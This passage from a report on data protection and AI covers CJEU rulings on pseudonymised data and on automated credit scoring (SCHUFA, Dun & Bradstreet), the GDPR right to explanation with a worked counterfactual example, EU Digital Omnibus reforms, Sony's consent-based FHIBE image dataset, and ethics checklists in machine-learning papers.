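The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this difference between holders on 4 September 2025, in a case involving the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. After taking over the handling of Banco Popular in Spain, the SRB invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

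The Court held that a personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the comments were information about the people who wrote them. It also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient cannot identify the people, even by combining the data with other information, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Court held that the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data, so it depends on whether the controller can identify them. The SRB could, so it had to name Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

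| Holder | Could it identify people? | Likely position under the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital that keeps the key | Yes | Personal data; it must tell patients about recipients |
| A university that receives coded records with detailed dates | Perhaps, from the dates alone | Probably personal data |
| A university that sees only coarse records in a locked system | Hardly | Possibly not personal data for the university |
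| Anyone who later obtains both records and key | Yes | Personal data again |

A university with Foresight's records would probably fall in the second row, since someone could recognise the mother of two without a key. The ruling helps most when the data contain little detail about each person. It also creates a practical difficulty, because whether the GDPR covers a file can change when the file passes to another organisation, and a recipient that claims to be outside the regulation has to be right that it couldn't identify anyone.

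The ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take account of it. The Court of Appeal reached a similar result on controllers' duties in a case between the retailer DSG and the ICO over stolen card data, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2026). The judges assessed identifiability from the controller's side, so DSG had to protect the data even if the thieves could not identify the cardholders.

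In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed writing the holder-by-holder approach into the definition of personal data. The member states' governments, in the Council, want to leave the definition alone and cover pseudonymised data in a new Article 25a. Neither version is law. Article 25a would sit among controllers' duties, after the article on data protection by design, rather than among the definitions that determine whether the GDPR applies. Under the Council's version, the Court's ruling would therefore probably remain the main test of whether a recipient holds personal data.

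### The Royal Free and DeepMind

England had been through a similar dispute. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving patient records to DeepMind, Google's AI company, to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury.

| | Royal Free and DeepMind | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 1.6 million | About 57 million |
| Records | With identities | Pseudonymised |
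| Company access | DeepMind processed the records | None |
| Purpose | Testing an app that used no machine learning | Training a generative model |
| Regulator | Public finding of a breach | No published decision |

In July 2017, after a year-long investigation, the ICO ruled that the deal "failed to comply with data protection law", as The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data* reports. It found that the trust had not told patients enough and that patients would not have expected this use of their data. The ICO did not fine the trust but had it sign a commitment to correct these failings.

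Foresight's safeguards were much better than the Royal Free's, but the disagreement over purpose is the same. The Royal Free treated safety tests of an app as part of treating patients, and the BMA and RCGP suspected that NHS England had stretched the meaning of Covid-19 research in a similar way. In November 2025 the government planned to open some of the pandemic data to other research, according to MediFormatica's *joint GP IT committee*. The title of the direction for this plan refers to "consented research", so it would hardly cover a model trained on patients' records without their consent.

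### The European Health Data Space

The EU has legislated in advance to permit such projects. Its European Health Data Space regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025. The regulation gives patients access to their electronic records across borders and creates a common system for reusing health data. The rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data, and from 2031 for some others, including genetic and clinical trial data. They do not apply in England.

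Permitted uses include health policy, official statistics, teaching, improving treatment, and health-related scientific research. The research category expressly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, among them AI systems and medical devices, if the work is meant to benefit patients or others who will use the results. Both companies and universities can apply. The regulation forbids using the data to make decisions that harm a person, to set insurance terms, to treat job applicants worse, or to advertise.

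Each country sets up a health data access body, which examines applications and issues permits, normally within three months. An applicant must state its purpose, justify the data it wants, and explain why it needs pseudonymised records if anonymous ones would not be enough. The application must also cover ethics review where national law requires it. The permit lets the applicant use the data in a secure environment for the stated purpose. The applicant still needs its own legal basis under the GDPR.

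Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. An opt-out affects permits issued afterwards, so it does not remove anyone from a project that has already started. Countries may let public bodies use the data of people who opted out, under strict conditions, for certain important purposes such as protecting public health.

A French or Polish team building a model like Foresight could thus apply for a permit to train a general health model without having to present it as Covid-19 research. The team would still have trouble using the model outside the secure environment, because users may take out only non-personal data. To release the model, they would have to show that nobody could extract patients' records from it.

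## Credit scoring at SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet: from training data to automated decisions

No hospital uses Foresight's predictions to make decisions about patients, but banks and phone companies act on predictions from credit agencies, often within seconds. The agencies base these predictions on other people's records. Article 22 of the GDPR deals with such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted it in two cases about companies that sell credit scores, SCHUFA in Germany and Dun & Bradstreet in Austria.

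### Article 22: conditions, exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision that rests on automated processing alone, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the ruling about SCHUFA, the judges divided this into three conditions, all of which must hold:

- There is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
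- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their finances, health or reliability.
- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant ones. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every automated result. Guidelines that the European data-protection authorities revised in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

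Article 22(1) of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the CJEU treats it as a ban in principle, with three exceptions. A company can therefore break the rule even if nobody complains.

| Exception | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person | At least human intervention, a chance for people to give their view, and a way to contest the decision |
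| EU or national law authorises the decision | The law itself must provide suitable safeguards. The CJEU requires the same three, along with sound statistics, correction of errors and protection against discrimination |
| The person explicitly consents | The same as for contracts |

Even under an exception, the decision may not be based on special-category data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The controller also needs a legal basis under Article 6. It must tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", in its privacy notice and when someone asks under Article 15. Lawyers argued for almost a decade about what that phrase requires.

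### Why the training data matter to the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR regulates automated decisions about people, not the training of models. A bank that fits a model to the records of 200,000 former borrowers needs a legal basis and must follow the GDPR's other rules, but it makes no decision about those borrowers by training the model. Article 22 can apply once the bank runs the model on a new applicant, who may not appear in the training data.

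However, the bank can hardly justify that decision without knowing its dataset. The CJEU describes SCHUFA's method as assigning a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as the group did. To explain a low score, the bank therefore has to know which characteristics it compared, how many past borrowers shared them, when they borrowed, and what it counted as a failure to pay. A datasheet written when the bank built the dataset would contain much of this information.

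A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records contain no repayment outcomes for applicants it refused. A model trained on these records will often be least reliable for the kinds of people the bank used to refuse.

The documentation of old datasets can also be wrong. Researchers have long tested credit models on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loans from the 1970s. In *South German Credit Data* (2019), Ulrike Grömping showed that its published description contained serious errors. Many teams had used one column to check for sex discrimination, but that column gives single men the same code as women who are not single, so nobody can recover the applicants' sex from it.

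On the day of its SCHUFA scoring ruling, the CJEU also held that data-protection law bars credit agencies from keeping the record of a person's discharge from debt after insolvency proceedings for longer than the public register does. The German register deletes the record after six months, but SCHUFA had kept it for three years.

### SCHUFA: when producing the score is the decision

SCHUFA tells companies how likely consumers are to pay. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judges call OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to sign contracts.

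Hesse's data-protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. On those facts the score met all three conditions for an automated decision, because the concept of a decision was broad enough to cover it, calculating it was profiling, and the bank's reliance on it made its effect significant.

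The judges also wanted to close a gap in the right to information. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring logic to OQ. The bank would have had to, but could not have done so, since lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores.

As a result, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court considered only one German provision that might authorise such scoring, paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. It doubted that the provision was valid, partly because paragraph 31 regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that a national law could not fix the result of the balancing test for legitimate interests in advance.

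The test depends on how customers use the score, which the agency does not control. The same score is an automated decision if the customer is a bank that nearly always follows it, but perhaps not if the customer also reads payslips and lends to many people with low scores. SCHUFA would have to find out how its customers use its scores, and the judges did not say how much reliance is enough. Still, if the test left out customers' behaviour, two companies could avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and the other make the decision.

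The reasoning also applies outside credit. If the narcolepsy lab ran its classifier on insurance applicants and sold the results to an insurer that almost always followed them, the lab might itself be making automated decisions about those applicants.

### The argument over a "right to explanation"

The SCHUFA ruling established who owes the information, but not how much detail it must contain. Scholars had disagreed about that since 2016, when Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. This worried many machine-learning researchers, because it is hard to say why a model with thousands of interacting variables gave a particular answer.

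Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They pointed out that the right to an explanation of a decision appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. Article 22 itself lists the rights to obtain human intervention, give one's view and contest the decision, but not a right to an explanation. They also argued that a privacy notice comes before any decision, so it can describe only how the system works in general, and that Article 15 repeats the wording of the notice requirements. On their reading, people had only a right to be informed about the system, which trade secrets might limit.

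Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person who receives it. It must at least let that person use their GDPR rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated from explaining the decision. Someone who knows how a scoring system works and which data went into it can usually work out why the score was low.

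In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale questioned whether explanations of automated decisions would help much even if the law required them. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to challenge a model, and explaining a refusal to one applicant does not reveal that the bank refuses most people in the same district. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties on the organisations that build and use these systems, such as impact assessments and certification.

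Wachter and colleagues had the better argument about the drafting history, since lawmakers had left a right to an explanation out of Article 22. But their reading made the right to contest a decision nearly useless, because someone who does not know why a bank refused a loan can only apply again.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person may demand

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judges call CK, because Dun & Bradstreet had determined through an automated assessment that she could not afford it. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

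After losing in court, Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, considered the company's earlier answer sufficient. That answer said the company had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and included a score suggesting that her credit was very good, so it could hardly have described the assessment that led to the refusal.

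CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list other scores from the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

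On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind an automated decision worked and of its result. Its main reason was the one Selbst and Powles had given, that people cannot contest a decision they do not understand. However complex the calculation, the company must explain briefly and in plain language the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their personal data it used and how.

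Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, since most people could not follow either. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the actual assessment differed from the one she had received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. She could also demand the credit profile itself under her ordinary right of access to her data.

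A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. SCHUFA's answer to OQ would therefore not be enough today. For the same reason, the judges rejected an Austrian law that generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret.

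The procedure is slow, though. CK won her case in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what she was entitled to know about a phone company's credit check. An authority also needs staff who understand a scoring model well enough to judge how much of it is really secret.

| Claim | Position after the 2025 ruling |
|---|---|
| People can ask why an algorithm decided as it did (Goodman and Flaxman) | Confirmed for decisions under Article 22 |
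| The GDPR requires only general information about the system (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi) | Rejected |
| The information must let people use their rights (Selbst and Powles) | Accepted |
| Trade secrets can limit the explanation (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi) | Accepted, but an authority or court decides how far |
| Explanations will not help people much (Edwards and Veale) | Still open, since it is a question about practice |

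The ruling covers only decisions that meet the three conditions of Article 22. If a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under this ruling. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills that gap by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring, even if a person took part in the decision.

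### A counterfactual for a refused loan

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how different data would have changed a result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018) as something companies could offer regardless of what the GDPR required. Their method works with any model that can score an invented applicant, because it doesn't require looking inside the model.

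They search for an imaginary applicant x′ who differs as little as possible from the real applicant x but gets the desired result y′. In symbols, they minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model. The squared term grows as the model's answer moves away from the desired result, and d measures how far the imaginary applicant is from the real one. They raise λ until the answer is close enough to y′. To calculate d, they divide the change in each variable by a typical difference between people in the dataset, the median absolute deviation, and add up the results. Without this step, a change of €100 in income would look a hundred times as large as one missed payment.

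Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least 500 points and uses this formula:

score = 500 + 0.05 × monthly income − 0.2 × monthly debt payments − 30 × missed payments + 5 × years at current address

Lena earns €2,000 a month, pays €500 a month on existing debts, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for four years. Her score is 500 + 100 − 100 − 60 + 20 = 460, so the bank refuses her a loan. The table shows how much each variable would have to change on its own for her to be approved.

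| Variable | Lena's value | Value needed | Typical difference between past borrowers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,000 | €2,800 | €400 | 2.0 |
| Monthly debt payments | €500 | €300 | €160 | 1.25 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Years at address | 4 | 12 | 5 | 1.6 |

The smallest change that would have reversed the decision is lower debt payments, so the bank could write that it would have approved the loan if Lena had been paying €300 a month on her debts instead of €500. She can understand that explanation and act on it without seeing the formula.

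The answer depends on the dataset as well as the model. If the typical difference in debt payments among past borrowers had been €80, the distance for the change in debt payments would be 2.5, and the nearest single change would be living at the same address for another eight years. That answer would be correct, but it would not help Lena. A bank can leave out variables that people cannot change, but this hides part of the reason for the refusal.

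A single counterfactual is also a poor basis for contesting a decision. Both missed payments might belong to another woman with the same name. Without them Lena would have scored 520, but a letter that mentions only her debts gives her no reason to check her payment record. A bank could also choose the least embarrassing counterfactual. If its formula included the postcode, it might write about debts rather than admit that she would have got the loan in a richer district. The CJEU requires that people can tell which of their data the company used. This should prevent such selective explanations, so the bank ought to list all four variables and give a counterfactual for each.

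That fuller answer comes close to revealing the formula. If Lena knows her score and the threshold, she can divide the 40 points she is missing by the €800 of extra income she would need and get the income weight, 0.05. A company with a simple model can therefore argue more strongly that a good explanation would reveal its secret formula. With a complex model, a few counterfactuals reveal much less about the rest of the calculation.

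### Testing for discrimination with sensitive data

Lena's counterfactuals would not show whether the bank refuses members of one ethnic group more often than others. To find out, the bank has to compare groups, which requires knowing applicants' ethnicity. Leaving ethnicity out of the training data does not solve the problem, because a model can infer it from postcodes, first names or shopping habits. The bank can test for differences by sex and age under the ordinary rules, but ethnicity is special-category data.

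Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the restriction on sensitive data achieves little if it covers only the columns that state such data openly, but may leave too little data to train a useful model if it covers everything correlated with those columns.

They also showed how a dataset can disadvantage a small group even when its members repay just as reliably. Suppose the bank has records of 1,000 borrowers from a large group and 100 from a small one, and 95% of each group repaid. The 95% confidence interval for the repayment rate starts at about 93.6% for the large group but at about 90.7% for the small one, because the small group has fewer records. A cautious bank that lends only where the lower end exceeds 92% would accept the large group and refuse the small one.

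Testing for such effects takes a lot of sensitive data. Suppose the bank knows the ethnicity of 1,000 applicants, and that it refused 180 of 900 in the majority (20%) and 30 of 100 in a minority (30%). The gap is 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 19, so the true difference could be negligible or very large. A more precise estimate would need many more records from the minority. The bank would then have to check whether the refused applicants in both groups were equally likely to repay, which is hard because it never lent to them.

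Under the GDPR alone, the bank's main legal basis for using applicants' ethnicity data is their explicit consent. Applicants may be reluctant to tell a lender their ethnicity, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The bank could instead guess ethnicity from names, but under the Court of Justice's 2023 Meta ruling even incorrect guesses are special-category data.

An exception in Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop them or put them on the market, process special-category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The provider first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It also had to pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict access to them, withhold them from other organisations,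 delete them after correcting the bias, and record why it had needed them.

Lawmakers widened the exception in 2026. A new Article 4a replaces Article 10(5) and also covers organisations that use AI systems they did not develop, as well as systems and models that are not high-risk (Barczentewicz, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*). The strict-necessity test and the safeguards remain. The Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). This part of the Omnibus package is law, while the changes to the GDPR are still proposals.

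A bank that buys its scoring system from another company can now itself use the exception for detecting and correcting bias, and so can a developer testing a general language model for bias against a religious group. The exception covers only this purpose, so the bank cannot use it to make ethnicity a factor in the credit decision. According to Barczentewicz, the exception relies on the substantial public interest ground in Article 9 of the GDPR, and the AI Act is the EU law that this ground requires.

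The exception permits testing for bias, but a bank that has never asked about ethnicity still has to obtain that data. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, so until then lenders may look for bias but have no duty under those rules to do so.

Marina Kaljurand, the social democrat rapporteur, objected in January 2026 that the "technological neutrality of the GDPR will no longer exist" if AI systems may process sensitive data to detect bias. She has a point, because a bank that scores applicants by hand could also discriminate but gets no such exception. A file recording customers' ethnicity could also leak, or the bank could find another use for it. But without the data, the bank can't find out whether its model discriminates, and outsiders are even less able to.

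### The proposed change to Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would also rewrite Article 22. It would drop the right not to be subject to an automated decision and list the cases in which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing". The three exceptions would stay, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

EDRi (2026) argues that turning a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions weakens the article as a safeguard, and that the new test of necessity gives controllers much more discretion. The change of form probably matters less than EDRi suggests, since the proposal would still allow such decisions only in the listed cases. The new test is more important. Today, a bank whose staff could assess loan applications by hand will struggle to show that it needs to leave the decision to a computer.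 Under the Commission's wording, having those staff would no longer count against it.

The member states' governments have changed their position more than once. Their first compromise left Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March. By May, Barczentewicz reports, they had reinstated the proposed change but restored the wording about a right. He considers the clarification about necessity the most useful part of the Commission's proposal and regrets that the governments moved it from the article to a recital.

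The June draft of the governments' mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), follows the same approach. Recital 38 would confirm that a controller may automate a decision even if a person could take it. If several automated methods work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive one. The EDPB would issue guidelines on when the article permits decisions based on profiling. The October position may differ on these points.

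If the June version became law, the ban in principle from the SCHUFA ruling would remain, and banks would have a better argument for the contract exception. It is less clear that credit agencies would have a better argument too. The exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which might include the bank's loan contract, but the CJEU has not ruled on whether SCHUFA could rely on it.

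Another amendment could affect people who ask for an explanation. The Commission's version would let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The governments' June draft would instead require the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, but a recital lists, as an example of abuse, a request made in order to demand compensation afterwards. OQ would be safe under either wording because she wanted to correct her records. A refused applicant who wants the explanation mainly as evidence for a discrimination claim might first have to defend their motives.

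## Sony's FHIBE image dataset: building on consent

To test for bias in software that analyses pictures of people, developers need to know characteristics such as the ethnicity of the people pictured. Many have used scraped photographs and had strangers guess each person's race and gender. Sony AI, the research arm of the Japanese electronics company, instead paid people for photographs of themselves, let them describe themselves, and obtained their written consent. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presents the resulting dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE).

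The dataset contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories. Sony built it to test finished models, and its terms ban training on the images except to develop tools that detect or reduce bias.

### How Sony recruited, informed and paid people

Sony hired data vendors, companies that find online workers for small paid tasks. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. Each could send up to ten photographs, including old ones. A second person could appear in a picture but also had to sign a consent form. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, add that Sony excluded people living in mainland China, in countries under American sanctions, and in California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Sony probably left out the four states because they have their own laws on biometric or other personal data. It did recruit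 people in the EU.

The vendors' invitations had to explain the project's aim, give the pay range, and say that pictures and personal details would be public. They also had to mention risks, such as strangers using the pictures to make deepfakes or pose as the person online. The consent form covered facial and biometric data, and the transfer of data to countries with weaker protection, including the United States. To avoid pressuring people, Sony told vendors not to reward anyone for recruiting others or guide anyone through sign-up.

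Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum. According to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (2025), vendors had to report in advance how they set each hourly rate and when they would tell people about it.

WCG Clinical, a commercial ethics review board, approved the study before collection began in April 2023. The Common Rule probably did not require this review, since Sony funded the project with its own money. Lawyers and Sony's AI ethics office also carried out a privacy impact assessment. The project counted as minimal risk, on the grounds that people run similar risks when they post pictures on social media.

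Some images also showed people who had not consented, such as passers-by in the background. Sony used an image generator to paint over them, along with licence plates and identity documents, and staff then checked every image by hand. About 10% of the images needed such changes.

### What the benchmark found

Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks, including finding faces and deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The groups with the best results more often included people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or were of Asian ancestry, while those with the worst results more often included people who were over 50, had darker skin or were of African ancestry. The pattern varied between models, so a developer cannot assume that its model has the same weaknesses.

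The detailed labels helped explain some of the gaps in performance between groups. Three face-verification models were less accurate for people who use "she", largely because their hairstyles varied more. A developer could therefore make these models less sensitive to changes in hairstyle, rather than collect more photographs of women. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, mostly because of grey or white beards.

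The researchers also tested two general models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures. When they asked BLIP-2 what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin. Both models are several years old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

FHIBE may make models look better than they are. Models scored higher on it than on web-scraped test sets for many tasks, probably because people in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the picture. It also has few images of many groups. Xiang and colleagues count 1,234 combinations of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and half of them have nine images or fewer.

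### The GDPR's conditions for consent

Articles 4 and 7 of the GDPR set the conditions for valid consent, and Article 9 adds another for special-category data. Sony designed its consent form to meet these conditions and gave every participant the right to withdraw, wherever they lived.

| Condition | What it requires | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | People can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it | Participants keep their pay if they withdraw, but the pay was high for people on low incomes |
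| Specific | Consent covers stated purposes | Mostly met: the terms limit use to testing for bias and reducing it |
| Informed | People know who the controller is, what it will do with the data, and that they can withdraw | Detailed information, but only in English |
| Unambiguous | A clear action, not silence or a box ticked in advance | Met by a signed form |
| Explicit, for special-category data | An express statement that covers the sensitive data | Met on paper; questions about disability and pregnancy were optional |
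| As easy to withdraw as to give | No extra obstacles | Largely met: an email or online request, followed by an identity check |

The invitations described the purpose as developing and evaluating AI, which is broader than the purpose in the terms. That wording alone would probably have been too vague, but Sony then allowed a narrower use than it had announced.

The English test is a weak check that people understood the consent form. They had to answer two of three multiple-choice questions correctly and could try twice. If every question had three options, like the example Xiang and colleagues give, someone who guessed would pass within two tries about 45% of the time. The form, which covers biometric data and international transfers, is also much harder to read than a vocabulary question.

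A controller must also be able to prove that people consented. Sony received 28,703 images and discarded 5,855, about a fifth, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that the sender was not the person in the picture. Staff then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, found 14 online, and removed those too. If the rate was the same among the people they did not check, 50 to 60 such people remain in the dataset. Some of them may have posted their own photographs and consented properly. Sony could have demanded identity documents, but it would then have held much more sensitive data about everyone.

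The consent is less useful to organisations that download the images. A company that does so becomes a controller for its own copy, and the participants could not have known its name when they signed. Broad consent might cover a university's research, but it would be less useful to a company testing a product. The company might have to rely on legitimate interests instead and, if it uses labels such as ancestry, on the AI Act's exception for detecting bias.

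### Does payment undermine free choice?

Paid consent raises the concern that money leads people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. This applies to FHIBE because 71.5% of the images come from lower-middle-income countries. At 12 times the minimum wage, an hour's work pays as much as a day and a half of minimum-wage work. Participants also cannot fully withdraw their images, since others may have copied them once they were public.

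However, the GDPR does not ban payment, and paying participants badly would hardly make their consent freer. They did not depend on Sony for a job, and they lose nothing by withdrawing. The main concern about payment in research ethics is that it can tempt people to ignore serious dangers, and most participants probably face little danger from a few published photographs. Their consent therefore probably counts as freely given under the GDPR. A later survey of what participants remembered agreeing to would be better evidence of consent than a signed form.

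Payment may have done more harm to people who never took part. Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, so a fraudster could earn more by submitting photographs of strangers from those groups. The images Sony removed as suspicious showed more older people and more people with lighter skin. Xiang and colleagues say they can only guess at the senders' motives, but they warn other dataset makers that fair pay can attract fraud.

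### What withdrawal can and cannot reach

Participants can withdraw consent by writing to Sony, which checks their identity, deletes the pictures and labels they want removed, and issues a new version of the dataset. If possible, it replaces the pictures with similar ones, for example of someone with the same pronoun and ancestry and of about the same age, so that scores stay roughly comparable between versions. Sony then emails users and tells them to delete the old version. Hutiri and Hoag give 30 days for handling a request, and Sony AI's *fhibe evaluation api*, a guide to its testing software, says that removals happen monthly. Sony also promises to keep no one's data for more than 20 years, even if they never withdraw.

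Duke could not have done this, because it had no list of users. Sony's users had to register and accept a contract, which also bans them from redistributing the images or making altered copies. That ban would have covered a cropped version like DukeMTMC-reID. But Sony did not vet applicants. Anyone with a working email address who accepted the terms could download the images at once, so some entries on its list may be false.

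Sony has since used its contract on a larger scale. FHIBE moved to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform set up by the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Under Sony's *Website Terms of Use*, updated on 8 October 2026, everyone who had downloaded FHIBE from the old site has lost their licence and must delete all copies. Users who still need the dataset have to get it again from Mozilla's platform. Sony cannot inspect users' computers to confirm that they have deleted the old copies.

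Participants also agreed that withdrawal would not affect publications, software or technology that others had already derived from their data. This causes little difficulty for publications, since a table of average scores identifies nobody, but more for trained models. Most developers are not allowed to train models on FHIBE, but a developer could use it to train a tool that corrects bias in face recognition. If someone could extract a participant's data from that tool, its developer probably could not refuse erasure just because the participant had signed that clause.

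### Cost, scale and what FHIBE says about training data

The images cost Sony about $308,500, or $10.75 for each one it received. It published only 10,318 of them, so each published image cost about $30. Quality checks, lawyers and the data platform added about $450,000, raising the cost to roughly $74 per published image. This excludes the cost of the 25 staff who worked on the project at various times over two to three years.

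CommonPool's curators trained their best model on 1.4 billion image-caption pairs. At FHIBE's price of $10.75 per image, that many images would cost about $15 billion. This comparison is somewhat unfair because FHIBE's price includes detailed labels that a pre-training set does not need, and most web images do not show a recognisable person. Xiang and colleagues mention GeoDE, a set of pictures without people, which cost $1.08 per image. Even at that price, 1.4 billion images would cost about $1.5 billion. Xiang and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to collect data this way at the scale that training requires.

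Datasets built on consent can include more people when each person has to do very little. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reports that Mozilla has collected more than 30,000 hours of speech from over a million people. That averages less than two minutes per person. Volunteers read sentences aloud for Mozilla's Common Voice project, and developers may train on the recordings. The Mozilla Foundation notes that since October 2025 developers have had to create an account and accept terms first. FHIBE has similar requirements for its users. Reading a sentence aloud is also less revealing than publishing a full-length photograph with one's age and ancestry.

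Testing a model on FHIBE reveals little about whether the model was built lawfully. Two of the face-verification models that Xiang and colleagues examined were trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, a celebrity image dataset that Microsoft has withdrawn. The image generator they used to paint over passers-by was a version of Stable Diffusion, which was also trained on scraped images. A company could therefore train a model on scraped images and still truthfully advertise that it had tested the model for bias on consented ones.

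Teams that want to check a model for bias can now use FHIBE instead of a withdrawn dataset. Sony's consent-based approach could also suit other small collections, such as medical images for a single disease. A pre-training set would face another obstacle besides cost. Sony can replace a picture in a test set within a month, whereas a developer whose model had memorised the picture might have to retrain the model.

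## Compliance statements in machine-learning papers: how researchers document what they did

Sony published a datasheet for FHIBE and an account of how it recruited and paid people. Most machine-learning papers disclose far less, often one line in a conference checklist or a short paragraph on ethics at the end. That may be an outsider's only evidence of how the research team dealt with ethics review or the GDPR.

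### Two statements and their gaps

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist that appears with their paper. Question 15, on human subjects, asks authors whether their paper describes the risks to participants, whether they told participants about those risks, and whether an IRB or equivalent body approved the research. They can answer "N/A" if their paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), which tested AI help with the checklist, reproduces the question's wording.

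*STRABLE* (2026) presents 108 tables for testing how well models predict from a mix of numbers and text. It answers N/A, explaining that "all datasets are aggregated from existing public sources". That answer is probably right under the Common Rule, because the researchers interacted with nobody and took their tables from publishers such as the World Bank and the US Food and Drug Administration.

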